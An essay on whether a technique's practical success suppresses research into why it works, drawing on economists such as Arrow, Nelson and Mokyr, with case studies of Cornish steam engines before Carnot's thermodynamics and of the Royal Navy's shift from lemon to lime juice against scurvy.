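# When the practical success of a technique suppresses research into why it works

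## What it means for success to suppress research

People have often used a technique for decades, and improved it considerably, before anyone could explain why it worked. The steam engine is the standard example, and others include citrus juice against scurvy, many drugs, and the neural networks behind current artificial intelligence. Economists, historians and scientists disagree about how a technique's practical success affects the basic research behind it, meaning research that aims to explain something, whether or not a use is in view. Some hold that success delays an explanation, because it makes finding one less urgent and draws money and talent into making more of what sells. Others hold that success speeds it up, because a machine or medicine that works for no known reason is a puzzle that attracts scientists.

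### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who complains that practice has outrun theory may mean any of four things.

The mildest claim is that people used the technique before anyone had explained why it worked. That lag alone is not evidence of suppression, because the instruments or mathematics needed for the explanation may not have existed yet. In that case, more funding would not have produced it sooner.

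A stronger complaint is neglect. It was possible to study why the technique worked, but nobody did, because users could get what they wanted from it without knowing.

In crowding out, some people wanted to know why the technique works, or would have, but money, people or access went to another kind of research that offered greater or quicker rewards. Neglect tends to end when people have a reason to ask, such as a failure they cannot fix, whereas crowding out can continue even while everyone agrees that the question matters.

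Lastly, someone may have found the explanation and kept it secret. The public still does not know why the technique works, but the research was done, so the remedy is disclosure rather than funding.

Only neglect and crowding out are suppression of research by success.

### The case for suppression

The best-known statement of the case is in *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the president in which Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the US government's wartime research office, asked for public funding of basic research. The volume contains a "perverse law": under pressure for immediate results, and unless deliberate policies prevent it, "applied research invariably drives out pure". In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes credits Bush with this idea and likens it to Gresham's Law, the rule that bad money drives out good.

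The wording, however, comes from an appendix, the report of a committee under the geographer Isaiah Bowman, and not from Bush's own chapters (National Science Foundation, 2023). It is probably impossible to find out which member of the committee or its staff wrote it. Backhouse and Maas (2017), in *A Road Not Taken*, examined the committee's papers and found that the staff's later recollections of who drafted what do not agree. Bush's own chapter on the subject is milder. He wrote that industry works under "the constant pressure of commercial necessity" and that, with some notable exceptions, basic science seldom makes satisfactory progress there.

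The committee called its claim a law, but the spending figures support a weaker claim. Between 1930 and 1940, by Bush's estimates, American industry roughly doubled its research spending, from $116 million to $240 million, and government spending nearly tripled, from $24 million to $69 million. Spending by universities, colleges and endowed institutes, which did most of the pure research, rose from about $25 million to about $36 million. So pure research's share of spending fell, but pure research probably did not shrink. Its share would also have fallen if applied research had grown on new money and taken nothing from pure research.

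The war is better evidence, because scientists really did leave one kind of research for another. The committee described much of wartime science as "an unhealthy success", achieved by disrupting or displacing basic work, and Bush noted that many leaders of radar development had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war. But a government moved them in an emergency, which is different from leaving to work on a profitable product. Not everyone on the committee thought that organised, practical work was bad for scientists, either. Backhouse and Maas report that the physicist Isidor Rabi estimated that at least three-quarters of the six hundred people at the Radiation Laboratory, the wartime radar centre, would like to stay on in a similar setting.

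Economists explained why firms would hold back, which the committee had not done. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, began with the point that research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Anyone who does buy it can reproduce it at little or no cost. Patents help only partly. If tests show that a metal resists high heat, everyone who later uses the metal for that property benefits from the finding, as does every inventor whom it prompts to test related metals, and no workable patent law could make them all pay. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow concluded that a market economy will spend too little on research, and that the shortfall will be worst in basic research, whose results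 serve only as inputs to further research. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, had made the related argument in 1959 that a basic finding is often useful in many fields, while a single firm works in only a few of them.

This gives firms a reason to neglect research, but it applies whether or not they already have a technique that works. Another part of Arrow's paper is more relevant because it compares how much a cost-saving invention is worth to different owners. Let P be a monopolist's profit with the old method and P′ its profit with the new one. An outside inventor who licenses a large improvement to a competitive industry can collect all of P′ in royalties. The monopolist gains only P′ − P, because it gives up the old profit to get the new one. With smaller improvements, the monopolist still gains less than the outside inventor would, because it sells fewer units than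 a competitive industry. A firm's existing profit is therefore a reason to look less hard for something better. It is doubtful how far this applies to explanations, because Arrow modelled cost savings. He also assumed that only the monopolist could invent, which isn't true for a company racing against several others.

Arrow wrote that basic research is likely to pay the firm that does it only if other firms cannot use the results. Firms that invest in an explanation therefore have a good reason to keep it secret, and an outsider who finds nothing in print cannot easily tell whether the work is secret or was never done. Patents can also restrict access. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, observed that holders of patents on scientific findings can decide who works with those findings, and that some had used this power to keep competing researchers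 out.

### The case that success attracts explanation

Nelson later wrote that in 1959 he had still partly believed that basic researchers take little interest in practical applications. His own study of the transistor changed his mind. A team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the mismatch led William Shockley back to the theory of semiconductors. Nelson cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg for the general point that new technologies have created or exposed some of the most challenging puzzles in science, including why those technologies worked.

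Rosenberg also doubted that commerce and basic research are inherently opposed. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020), he wrote that the most successful American industrial laboratories had shown that fundamental research is possible in a commercial, "mission-oriented" setting. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, he argued that a firm might pay for such research because it may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and because its scientists may have motives that differ from their employer's. But he thought firms that plan further ahead are more likely to do basic research, so the Bowman committee's worry about pressure for quick results may still apply.

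Stokes objected to the picture behind the "law". Readers of Bush had come to imagine research as a line from basic to applied, on which a step toward one end is a step away from the other. Stokes argued that Louis Pasteur belongs at both ends, because he wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level and pursued that understanding through work on silkworms, anthrax in sheep, rabies, and the spoilage of milk, wine and vinegar. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two separate questions, whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Niels Bohr's work on the atom meets only the first criterion, and Thomas Edison's work on electric light only the second. Pasteur's work meets both, and Stokes called this kind of work use-inspired basic research. The Bowman committee had come near the same difficulty when one of its drafts mentioned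 Pasteur in a discussion of pure research. Backhouse and Maas found a question mark beside the text in the handwriting of Henry Guerlac, a historian on the staff.

Pasteur's work and the transistor show that the two aims can go together, but not how often they do. Both cases are famous because somebody took the puzzle up. Stokes repeats Rosenberg's example of the opposite. Edison heated a filament in a vacuum and noticed a current flowing from it across the empty space, now called the Edison effect. He wrote it down and went back to electric lighting. Rosenberg thought Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to consider what the effect meant.

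The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rosenberg and Stokes asked where scientific problems come from, and the Bowman committee asked how scientists spend their time under pressure. Both can be right, because a new technology can raise an excellent scientific problem and also keep most of the people who could solve it busy with other work.

### What the lack of an explanation costs

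Suppressing research into why a technique works matters mainly if explained techniques serve people better than unexplained ones. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and a winner of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that they do. *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System* (Mokyr, 2002) divides useful knowledge into two sets. Propositional knowledge describes natural phenomena and regularities, including science but also facts such as the direction of the trade winds and that oil lubricates. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for doing something, like recipes. A technique's epistemic base is the propositional knowledge that supports it, or roughly what people know about why it works. The base can be wide or narrow. When people know only that a technique works, Mokyr calls it a "singleton technique".

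In his account, the width of the base determines how well people can improve a technique, extend it to new uses, make it cheaper and adapt it to new conditions. Inventions with a narrow base tend to stop improving fairly soon after they appear. Nelson explains that a wider base helps because inventors who know the underlying science can judge earlier which changes are promising, and can test a design without building it at full scale. Without that knowledge they have to try things one after another, which is slow and expensive, and they learn little from a success under one set of conditions about what will work under another.

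Mokyr adds that a technique's base need not be true, since people got good use out of Ptolemaic astronomy. He also says that when a technique visibly works, people become more confident in whatever theory they hold about it, right or wrong. Success can therefore also cause neglect by leading people to stop looking for an explanation because they believe they already have one.

Techniques with a narrow base can still produce large gains. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a tinkerer who drew on no broader scientific principles, as Econlib points out. Much of the British Industrial Revolution rested on similar know-how. Mokyr's claim is about whether such gains continue, and "fairly soon" is too vague to settle every case, so fifty years of steady improvement by trial and error could count for or against him.

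Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar at Harvard, considers the people who rely on a technique rather than those who try to improve it. He says that people who rely on answers they cannot explain build up "intellectual debt", and his usual example is aspirin. The debt can be worth taking on, as when a drug saves lives but nobody knows how it works. But without a theory, people get no warning of where the answers will fail. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it still looked like the same cat, and Google's image-recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. The debt also compounds, because as unexplained drugs multiply, the number of combinations to check for bad interactions grows much faster than the number of drugs. Zittrain worries most that theory will be crowded out, because companies may be satisfied with answers alone and funders who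 reward answers may steer academics away from theory too. He presents this as a possibility and offers little evidence that it has happened.

Zittrain was writing mainly about machine learning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer runs the network on data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a very large number of times. Deep learning is the training of networks that have many layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Engineers know every step of this procedure and can read every weight, but they do not know why the result is as good as it is. The science of deep learning uses theory and experiment to study why training works and what determines its results. Interpretability is research into what happens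 inside a trained network when it produces an output.

### Four questions for each case

The histories of engines, medicines, aircraft and neural networks differ too much for one test to fit all of them, but we can ask the same questions about each.

1. How long did people use the technique before they could explain it? This measures the lag and nothing else. The answer also depends on what counts as an explanation, since a partial one may come decades before a full one.
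2. Did the means to close the gap exist earlier? If the necessary instruments, mathematics or neighbouring science arrived only shortly before the explanation did, there was little for success to suppress.
3. Did success draw people, money or access away from the explanation? A yes points to crowding out. If the means existed and nothing drew researchers away, neglect is the likelier diagnosis, unless somebody had the answer and kept it secret.
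4. What reopened the question, and what did the answer bring? If Mokyr is right, people should return to the question when improvement stalls or the technique fails somewhere new, and the answer should make further improvement easier. An explanation that changed nothing in practice would suggest that the delay had cost users little.

The question about people and money is the hardest to answer because it requires comparing the field with how it would have developed over the same years without the success. Records may show that a company hired a theorist, but not what that theorist would have worked on otherwise, or whether he or she would have entered the field at all if the technique had been less successful. Success enlarges a field and also redirects the people in it, and these two effects work against each other, as the American figures for the 1930s suggest. Researchers can partly answer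 the question by comparing scientists who moved to industry with similar ones who stayed, or fields that received money at different times. But the people who move are seldom a random sample, and even a count of the papers that went unwritten would not show whether any of them would have contained the explanation.

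## Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built a steam engine near Birmingham in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, took shape only around 1850. In the years between, engineers cut the coal that the best engines burned for a given amount of pumping by more than nine-tenths, without a sound theory of how heat produces motion.

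### How engineers saved coal

In Newcomen's engine, steam at barely above atmospheric pressure filled an upright cylinder below a piston. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston hung from one end of a pivoted beam and the pump rod from the other, so the falling piston worked the pump. The first engine produced about six horsepower at fourteen strokes a minute, according to Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine*.

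The cold water chilled the cylinder as well as the steam, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal before it could do useful work. Coal mines could afford the wasted fuel, but the tin and copper mines of Cornwall could not, because their coal came by sea from Wales. Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water that an engine raised one foot by burning one bushel (84 lb) of coal.

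John Smeaton, a civil engineer, built a small model engine and varied its parts one at a time until he found the best proportions, but he kept Newcomen's principle. James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, changed the principle in 1765, when he thought of letting the steam rush into a second vessel and condense there, so that the cylinder could stay hot while the condenser stayed cold. He patented the separate condenser in 1769.

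The next large saving came from using steam "expansively". The engineer shuts the inlet valve partway through the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder keeps expanding and pushing the piston, with decreasing force, without using more coal. Watt had patented this too, but low-pressure steam has little force left once it starts to expand. In 1812 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick combined high-pressure steam, expansion and a condenser in one pumping engine. Over the next three decades, others in Cornwall raised the pressure, cut off the steam earlier, built bigger boilers and took more care to prevent heat loss.

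The figures in the table come from Nuvolari (2001), *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, and William Pole (1844), *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*.

| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engines without Smeaton's improvements | 7.0 |
| Smeaton's engine of 1772 | 9.45 |
| Watt's early pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's mature design | 26 |
| Seventeen Watt engines at work in Cornwall, 1793 | average 19.6 |
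| Cornish engines, 1821 | average 28, best 47 |
| Cornish engines, early 1840s | average above 50, best above 100 |

### What the engine owed to science

According to a popular saying, science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. People usually credit it to the biochemist Lawrence Henderson, but Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine* lists it only as "attributed". Even Newcomen's engine depended on earlier science, though some people claim that the steam engine owed science nothing. Atmospheric pressure drove its piston, and Torricelli and Pascal had established the existence of that pressure in the previous century. Otto von Guericke, Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin then looked for ways to make it do work. In 1690 Papin published a design for a cylinder in which condensing steam left a vacuum under a piston. Ferguson calls this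 line of work an indispensable prerequisite of Newcomen's engine.

No record of Newcomen's education or sources survives, so the claim that he had read Papin is only an assumption. His main improvement was to spray the cold water inside the cylinder instead of over the outside, which raised the engine's speed from three or four strokes a minute to twelve or more. Marten Triewald, a Swedish engineer of the time, reported that Newcomen discovered this by accident, when water leaked into an experimental cylinder and the piston came down hard enough to smash the machine. Newcomen still had to work out the cause from the wreckage.

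How much Watt owed to theory is harder to settle. He was surprised to find that steam could heat about six times its own weight of cold water to boiling point. He asked Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow, who explained it by latent heat, the heat that water absorbs when it turns to steam and releases when it condenses. Crawford (2018) writes that this understanding led directly to the separate condenser, and Watt's friend John Robison had said something similar in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Watt denied it. In a letter printed as *History of the Origin of Mr Watt's Improvements on the Steam-Engine*, he granted that the theory had helped him calculate how much steam and cold water an engine needed, but said that it "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made". He said those improvements rested on facts that had long been known.

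Watt's account is plausible, although he wrote it about fifty years after the event and inventors have some reason to play down their teachers. Anyone could see that heating and cooling the cylinder at every stroke wasted steam, and latent heat mainly showed how large the waste was.

Trevithick also asked the mathematician Davies Giddy how much power he would lose by letting high-pressure steam escape into the air instead of condensing it, and Giddy told him at once that he would lose one atmosphere of pressure. So by about 1800, people's understanding of why the engine worked covered the pressure of air and steam and the quantity of heat that steam carries, but nobody could say how much work a given quantity of heat could do.

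### What held understanding back

Watt's patent, which is usually blamed for slow progress on steam engines, restricted building engines but not studying heat. Parliament extended the patent to 1800. It covered every engine with a separate condenser, and Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton refused to license improvements. This blocked Jonathan Hornblower, who built an engine in 1781 that used the same steam in two cylinders in turn. Nuvolari concludes that the patent did great harm to innovation, but Hornblower's engine is weak evidence for that. In practice it was no more efficient than Watt's, according to the essay *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*. Progress also did not resume when the patent lapsed. Cornish mine owners, no longer paying royalties, let their engines deteriorate for about ten years.

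Watt's satisfaction with his own design may have mattered as much. He kept to low pressure, and Pole says that after testing one Cornish engine, Watt called it perfect and reportedly said that no further improvement could be expected. Within half a century the duty had risen four- or five-fold. Manufacturers in the north of England stayed with Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s, and the engineer William Fairbairn complained that he had to contend for years with their "fears and prejudices". The fears had some basis, because high-pressure boilers often burst.

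Engineers who did use high-pressure steam could badly misjudge how it would behave. Arthur Woolf revived Hornblower's two-cylinder idea with high-pressure steam in the early 1800s. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the air, steam at 30 pounds to thirty times, and so on. Boyle's law, which says that a gas's volume varies inversely with its total pressure, gives a little over two times for the first case. Woolf therefore made his high-pressure cylinder far too small to supply the second cylinder. When the engine failed, he kept his theory and looked for a leak in the pistons. He needed years of trial and error to build an engine that beat Watt's.

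These mistakes came from a shared picture of the engine as a kind of water wheel, with steam pushing the piston as water pushes a paddle. It was a natural picture. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* points out that a visitor to an early engine would have seen rods, pressure and flow but not the burning coal, and that most early builders had also worked on water wheels. On this view, the cylinder had to be warm enough to keep steam from condensing, but there was no clear reason to keep it as hot as possible. Watt's patent had recommended insulating the cylinder, but for half a century builders treated this as optional.

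Physicists still lacked the general concept of energy, which can change from heat into work but never appears from nothing. Most thought of heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that nothing could create or destroy. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used this theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the results in the Cornish reports broke the laws of nature. According to Pole's figures, the best Cornish engines had passed that limit by 1821. Palmer rejected good measurements because they contradicted an accepted but mistaken theory.

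### Published results in place of a theory

The reports that Palmer disbelieved came from *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly paper that let every engineer see which designs did best. In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers, unhappy with their engines, had asked the respected mine captain Joel Lean to publish the duty, design and operating methods of the county's engines. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari treats the paper as a substitute for science, because engineers who could not predict the effect of a change from principles could compare many engines and copy what worked.

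The arrangement suited investors, who usually held shares in several mines and so gained when engines improved across the district. It suited engineers because they worked from one commission to the next and wanted a public record of their skill. Many engineers also stopped patenting. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% in the years up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engines were the most economical in the country.

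Duty climbed steeply from 1811 until about 1846. How much of the rise was due to the *Reporter* is uncertain, because Trevithick's high-pressure engine appeared a year after it began and the copper mines were expanding and buying new engines throughout. But the openness did not lead the engineers to a theory. Ranking the engines they had was enough to let them keep building better ones for thirty-five years.

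### Carnot's argument

In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* (1824), Sadi Carnot, a young French military engineer, wrote that steam engines already worked mines, drove ships and forged iron, but that their theory was "very little understood" and that people were still trying to improve them "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work that heat could do, and whether another substance might do better than steam.

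Carnot observed that in every steam engine, heat goes from something hot, the furnace, to something cold, the condenser. The steam only carries it. Heat therefore can't drive an engine unless it has somewhere colder to go. Carnot compared this to a waterfall, whose power depends on the amount of water and the height of the drop. In an engine, the difference in temperature corresponds to the height.

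It follows that whenever heat passes directly from a hot body to a colder one, without making anything expand, a chance to do work has been lost. A perfect engine would never let bodies at different temperatures touch. Carnot imagined one, a cylinder of air with a piston, a hot body A and a cold body B:

1. The air touches A and expands, taking in heat and staying at A's temperature.
2. With A removed, the air goes on expanding and cools until it is as cold as B.
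3. The air touches B while the piston compresses it, giving up heat and staying at B's temperature.
4. With B removed, the piston compresses the air further, which warms it until it is as hot as A again.

The air is hotter at any given volume while it expands than while the piston compresses it, so it pushes harder during expansion and the cycle yields more work than it uses. The cycle can also run backwards, using the same amount of work to carry the same heat from B to A.

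If an engine got more work than Carnot's from the same heat between the same two temperatures, part of that work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body, A. The rest would be left over, and the two engines could repeat this forever, producing work from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible, so no engine can do better than the reversible one. The argument applies whether the cylinder holds steam, air, alcohol or anything else, so the limit must depend only on the two temperatures.

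Sadi Carnot made good use of the water-wheel picture, which had misled many engineers. Baracca (2023), in *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency*, traces the idea to Smeaton's research on water wheels. Carnot's father, Lazare, had extended Smeaton's standards of efficiency to mechanical machines in general, and Sadi applied the same thinking to heat.

Carnot could also explain why high pressure saved coal. Steam at high pressure is hotter, so the engine can use a larger temperature drop. An engine with a boiler at 160°C and a condenser at 40°C uses a drop of 120 degrees, while burning coal can supply one of more than 1,000. He estimated that the best Cornish engines did about a twentieth of the work their coal could theoretically do. But he lacked the conversion rate between heat and work. At the modern rate, his theoretical maximum comes to about 30% more than all the energy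 in the coal.

### Neglect and repair

Carnot paid for 600 copies of his book himself, according to a passage quoted on Asimov Press, and hardly anyone noticed it. He was reserved, had little standing in the army after his father's exile, and died of cholera in 1832 at the age of thirty-six. Two years later Émile Clapeyron, a railway engineer, restated the argument in calculus and drew it as a graph of pressure against volume, with the area inside the loop equal to the work done. Watt's firm had used such diagrams since 1796 to measure the power of its engines. Clapeyron's paper gave engine builders the theory in a form they could read, but they still made no practical use of it.

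In 1849 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published an account of Carnot's theory that finally drew attention to it. Carnot had assumed that all the heat entering an engine comes out again at the cold end, just as all the water entering a mill flows out below it. By 1849 James Joule had cast serious doubt on this assumption by showing that friction in a moving liquid generates heat, which should be impossible if heat is a fluid that cannot be created. Thomson discussed Joule's results and admitted that the theory of heat might need a new foundation, but he kept Carnot's assumption for the time being.

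Rudolf Clausius and Thomson removed it over the next two years. An engine turns part of the heat into work, and only the remainder reaches the cold body. This invalidated Carnot's proof, since a better engine coupled to a reversed one would no longer create work from nothing. But if all the better engine's work went into driving the reversed one, the pair would carry heat from the cold body to the hot one with no outside effort. Clausius took it as a law that this never happens, so Carnot's conclusion survived. Carnot had begun the repair himself in private notes, which his brother printed decades later. They treat heat as a form of motion and give a rate for converting it into work.

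### What the formula added

With temperature measured in kelvin, from absolute zero, the heat that a perfect engine must discard stands to the heat it takes in as the cold temperature stands to the hot one. The rest can become work, so:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

If an engine's condenser is at 40°C (313 K), steam at 100°C (373 K) gives a maximum efficiency of 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. Steam at 180°C (453 K) raises the maximum to 1 − 313/453, or about 31%.

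Engineers had learned by trial that higher pressure saved coal, but not where the savings would end. Steam at 180°C has about ten times the pressure of steam at 100°C, but the maximum possible efficiency less than doubles, because it depends on temperature and the pressure of steam rises much faster than its temperature. That gave engineers a reason to consider hot air, which can be very hot without being at an extreme pressure. They could also stop hoping for a fluid that would yield more work between the same temperatures. Inventors had built engines to run on alcohol vapour, and Carnot could say without testing one that its extra power was imaginary. Engineers could also see how much room for improvement remained. If a kilogram of coal gives the heat that Carnot assumed, Newcomen's engine turned less than 1% of it into useful work and the best Cornish engines about 12%.

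Macquorn Rankine, an engineering professor in Glasgow, helped bring the theory into practice by explaining it to builders in the 1850s. John Elder, a marine engineer in his circle, put two-cylinder engines into ships, probably with Rankine's advice on keeping the cylinders hot. One of these ships, the *Valparaiso*, burned 25% less coal than an equivalent single-cylinder ship. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, by about 1890 engines that expanded the steam in three stages needed about one and a half pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, compared with the five pounds typically burned by ocean steamers a few decades earlier.

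That is a large gain, but one and a half pounds of coal per horsepower-hour is equivalent to a duty of about 110 million, hardly more than the best Cornish engines had reached in the 1840s without the theory. Those engines were slow and filled a building, so the theory probably helped engineers get the same economy from a marine engine. Better boilers and steel would have brought some of that improvement anyway.

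### The four questions

The theory of heat lagged Newcomen's engine by 112 years if we count to Carnot and about 138 if we count to Clausius and Thomson. People already understood the role of air pressure before Newcomen built the engine.

Carnot's reasoning needed no new instrument and little mathematics, and someone might have found it around 1800, when the main facts about steam and compressed gases were becoming known. A correct and usable theory, however, required Joule's experiments of the 1840s and good measurements of steam, and Carnot complained several times that the data he needed were not yet available. The engines' practical success could therefore have delayed the first idea by a couple of decades and its acceptance by another twenty-five years, but it can hardly account for the whole 138-year delay.

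There is little sign of crowding out. Boulton and Watt's patent kept rivals from building engines, but there is no record of physicists giving up the study of heat for better-paid work on pumps. Neglect seems more likely among the Cornish engineers, who had an effective way to improve their engines and did not need to know why it worked. Neglect may also explain why builders ignored Clapeyron, though they could have done so just because the author was obscure and the theory of heat was doubtful.

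Carnot was drawn to the steam engine because it was important and nobody could explain it. Cornish duty was still rising when he wrote, so a stall of the kind Mokyr's account would predict did not reopen the question. Thomson came to the subject through Carnot's theory and its conflict with Joule's experiments. Duty did level off after about 1846, just before the repaired theory arrived, but Cornish copper mining declined soon afterwards and fewer new engines were built. It is therefore hard to tell whether duty stopped rising because trial and error had reached its limit or only because demand for new engines had fallen.

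## Lemon juice and scurvy

Unlike the Cornish engineers, who kept the savings they had made despite having no theory of heat, the Royal Navy lost what it had gained. It had a cure for scurvy in lemon juice by 1795, but replaced it around 1860 with another juice that did little or nothing. Nobody worked out what had gone wrong for almost sixty years.

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body uses to make collagen, a component of skin, blood vessels and scar tissue. The gums swell, the teeth loosen, old wounds hurt again, and without treatment the patient dies. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, according to *L-Ascorbic Acid*, but people have to get it from food. Fresh fruit, vegetables and meat all supply it. Heat, light and air destroy it and copper speeds up the loss, so the preserved food on sailing ships had hardly any.

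Sailors knew by 1498 that oranges and lemons helped against scurvy, but nobody knew why before the twentieth century. Harriette Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* describes four ships that left England for the East in 1600. One crew drank lemon juice every day and stayed well, while 105 men on the other three ships died of scurvy.

### Lind's trial

James Lind, a naval surgeon, tested the remedy fairly. On 20 May 1747, aboard HMS *Salisbury*, he chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as alike as he could find. He housed them together, fed them the same meals and gave each pair a different treatment. The table follows the account he published in 1753 in *Of the prevention of the scurvy*.

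| Daily treatment for two men | What Lind saw |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A quart of cider | Slightly better gums and less weakness after a fortnight |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid) | Cleaner mouths from gargling with it, but nothing more |
| Vinegar | No remarkable change |
| Half a pint of sea water | No remarkable change |
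| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients | No remarkable change |

The fruit ran out after six days, while the other treatments went on for two weeks. Only two men received each treatment, but the difference in results was hard to miss. The James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?* reports that some historians suspect Lind made the trial up, because his patients do not appear on the ship's sick list.

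Lind wrote that oranges and lemons were "the most effectual remedies for this distemper at sea", but he gave the trial only four pages of a 450-page book. He thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion with several causes, including foul air and too little exercise, and he never concluded that men got it simply because they had no fruit. In the 1772 edition he reported relieving hundreds of patients with lemon juice, but he also named confinement as a principal cause of the disease's severity at sea.

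Lind also weakened his own remedy. Because fresh fruit rots, he told ships to heat the juice for several hours into a syrup called "rob", which he said would keep for years. Hughes (1975), in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, followed the recipe with oranges and measured the vitamin C. Half of it was lost during heating, and 87% was gone after 28 days in storage. Lind's bottled gooseberries had none left after five weeks. Lind also recommended pickled onions, but Hughes found no measurable vitamin C in commercial ones. Lind had promised to propose nothing "dictated merely from theory", yet he gave no sign of having tested the syrup, although the method he had used to test the fruit would have worked for it too.

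### The Navy adopts lemon juice

The Navy took another 42 years to act on Lind's book. In his commentary for the James Lind Library, the medical historian Ulrich Tröhler argues that the delay was less foolish than it looks, at least for the first thirty years. Officials received a stream of proposed cures, lemon juice was an old one, and the syrup did not work. Malt was cheaper and easier to store. James Cook recommended it after his voyage of 1772–75, on which nobody died of scurvy, although the fresh vegetables he collected at every landing, rather than the malt, probably protected his crew.

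During the American War of Independence, naval doctors began counting cases and comparing treatments across whole fleets. One of them, Gilbert Blane, later joined the board responsible for sick seamen. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed from England to Madras with lemon juice in the men's daily grog, and after 23 weeks at sea the crew had no scurvy. The next year the Admiralty agreed to issue lemon juice across the navy. After two weeks at sea, each man received an ounce a day with an ounce and a half of sugar.

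The naval hospital at Haslar, near Portsmouth, admitted 1,457 men with scurvy in 1780 and only two between 1806 and 1810. These figures come from one hospital, and 1780 was a bad year for scurvy in the Navy, but so large a fall leaves little doubt that the disease had declined sharply. In *The Conquest of Scurvy*, Lloyd (1963) estimates that the fleet consumed more than one and a half million gallons of lemon juice during the long war with France. The Navy bought many of its lemons in Sicily.

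### From lemons to limes

Around 1860 the Admiralty began buying West Indian limes instead of lemons. The limes grew on British plantations and may have been cheaper. People called the juice of either fruit "lime juice", and botanists of the time classed the two as varieties of one species. Many people also believed that acid cured scurvy, as Maciej Cegłowski explains in an essay on his site Idle Words (2010), and by that reasoning limes should have worked better because they were more acidic. Lind's trial had already given good reason to doubt that acid was the cure, since the men who took sulphuric acid or vinegar had not recovered.

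Fresh lime juice is about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. The Navy's juice had also stood in settling tanks open to the air and passed through copper pipes, and by the time sailors drank it, it often gave no measurable protection. Nobody in charge of the supply had any reason to worry about the tanks or pipes, because nobody knew the juice contained a fragile substance. The danger of what Zittrain calls intellectual debt is that people who cannot explain an answer get no warning of where it will fail.

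The mistake should have shown up in sick sailors, but a person can live on a deficient diet for four to eight months before clear symptoms of scurvy appear. Steamships had shortened voyages so much that few sailors besides whalers now spent that long without fresh food. The Navy no longer kept large fleets at sea for months on end, and canned food was improving. Most crews would have stayed healthy without juice, but their good health seemed to confirm that the limes worked.

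### The Nares expedition and tainted meat

In 1875 George Nares took two ships, the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, to the Arctic to try for the North Pole. The crews wintered in the ice and drank their lime juice daily. When a sledging party set out the next spring, two men had scurvy within days, and half were sick within five weeks. Scurvy develops slowly, so they had probably been short of vitamin C all winter. Some men who had stayed aboard and never missed a dose fell ill too.

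An Admiralty inquiry reached no satisfactory conclusion. An earlier Arctic ship, the *Investigator*, had gone more than two years without scurvy in the 1850s, and we now know that it carried lemon juice. But its surgeon, Alexander Armstrong, attributed the crew's health to a long list of hygienic measures. According to a notice of his book in *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859), they included dry decks, flannel next to the skin, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness, which he recommended encouraging with a band. Such a list made it hard to tell which measure the second expedition had lacked.

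Doctors began to doubt the juice itself, and an expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894–97 seemed to prove them right. The men who ate fresh polar bear and took no lime juice stayed well. Those on the ship refused bear and ate canned and salted meat. They got scurvy even though they took lime juice under a doctor's supervision, and two of them died. Bacteriologists had recently explained several other diseases, so doctors naturally suspected that bacteria in badly preserved meat produced a poison, which they called ptomaine.

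Frederick Jackson, who had led the expedition, and the physician Vaughan Harley tested this on monkeys. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical journal article, reports that monkeys fed meat from freshly opened tins stayed free of scurvy, while those fed from tins that had stood open for days developed what looked like the disease. A third group ate the sour meat plus an apple or a banana each day and became less ill. The article calls two or three dozen experiments too few to settle such an important question. The diagnosis is also doubtful because, according to Idle Words, the monkeys in what appears to be the same experiment died within days, which is very fast for scurvy.

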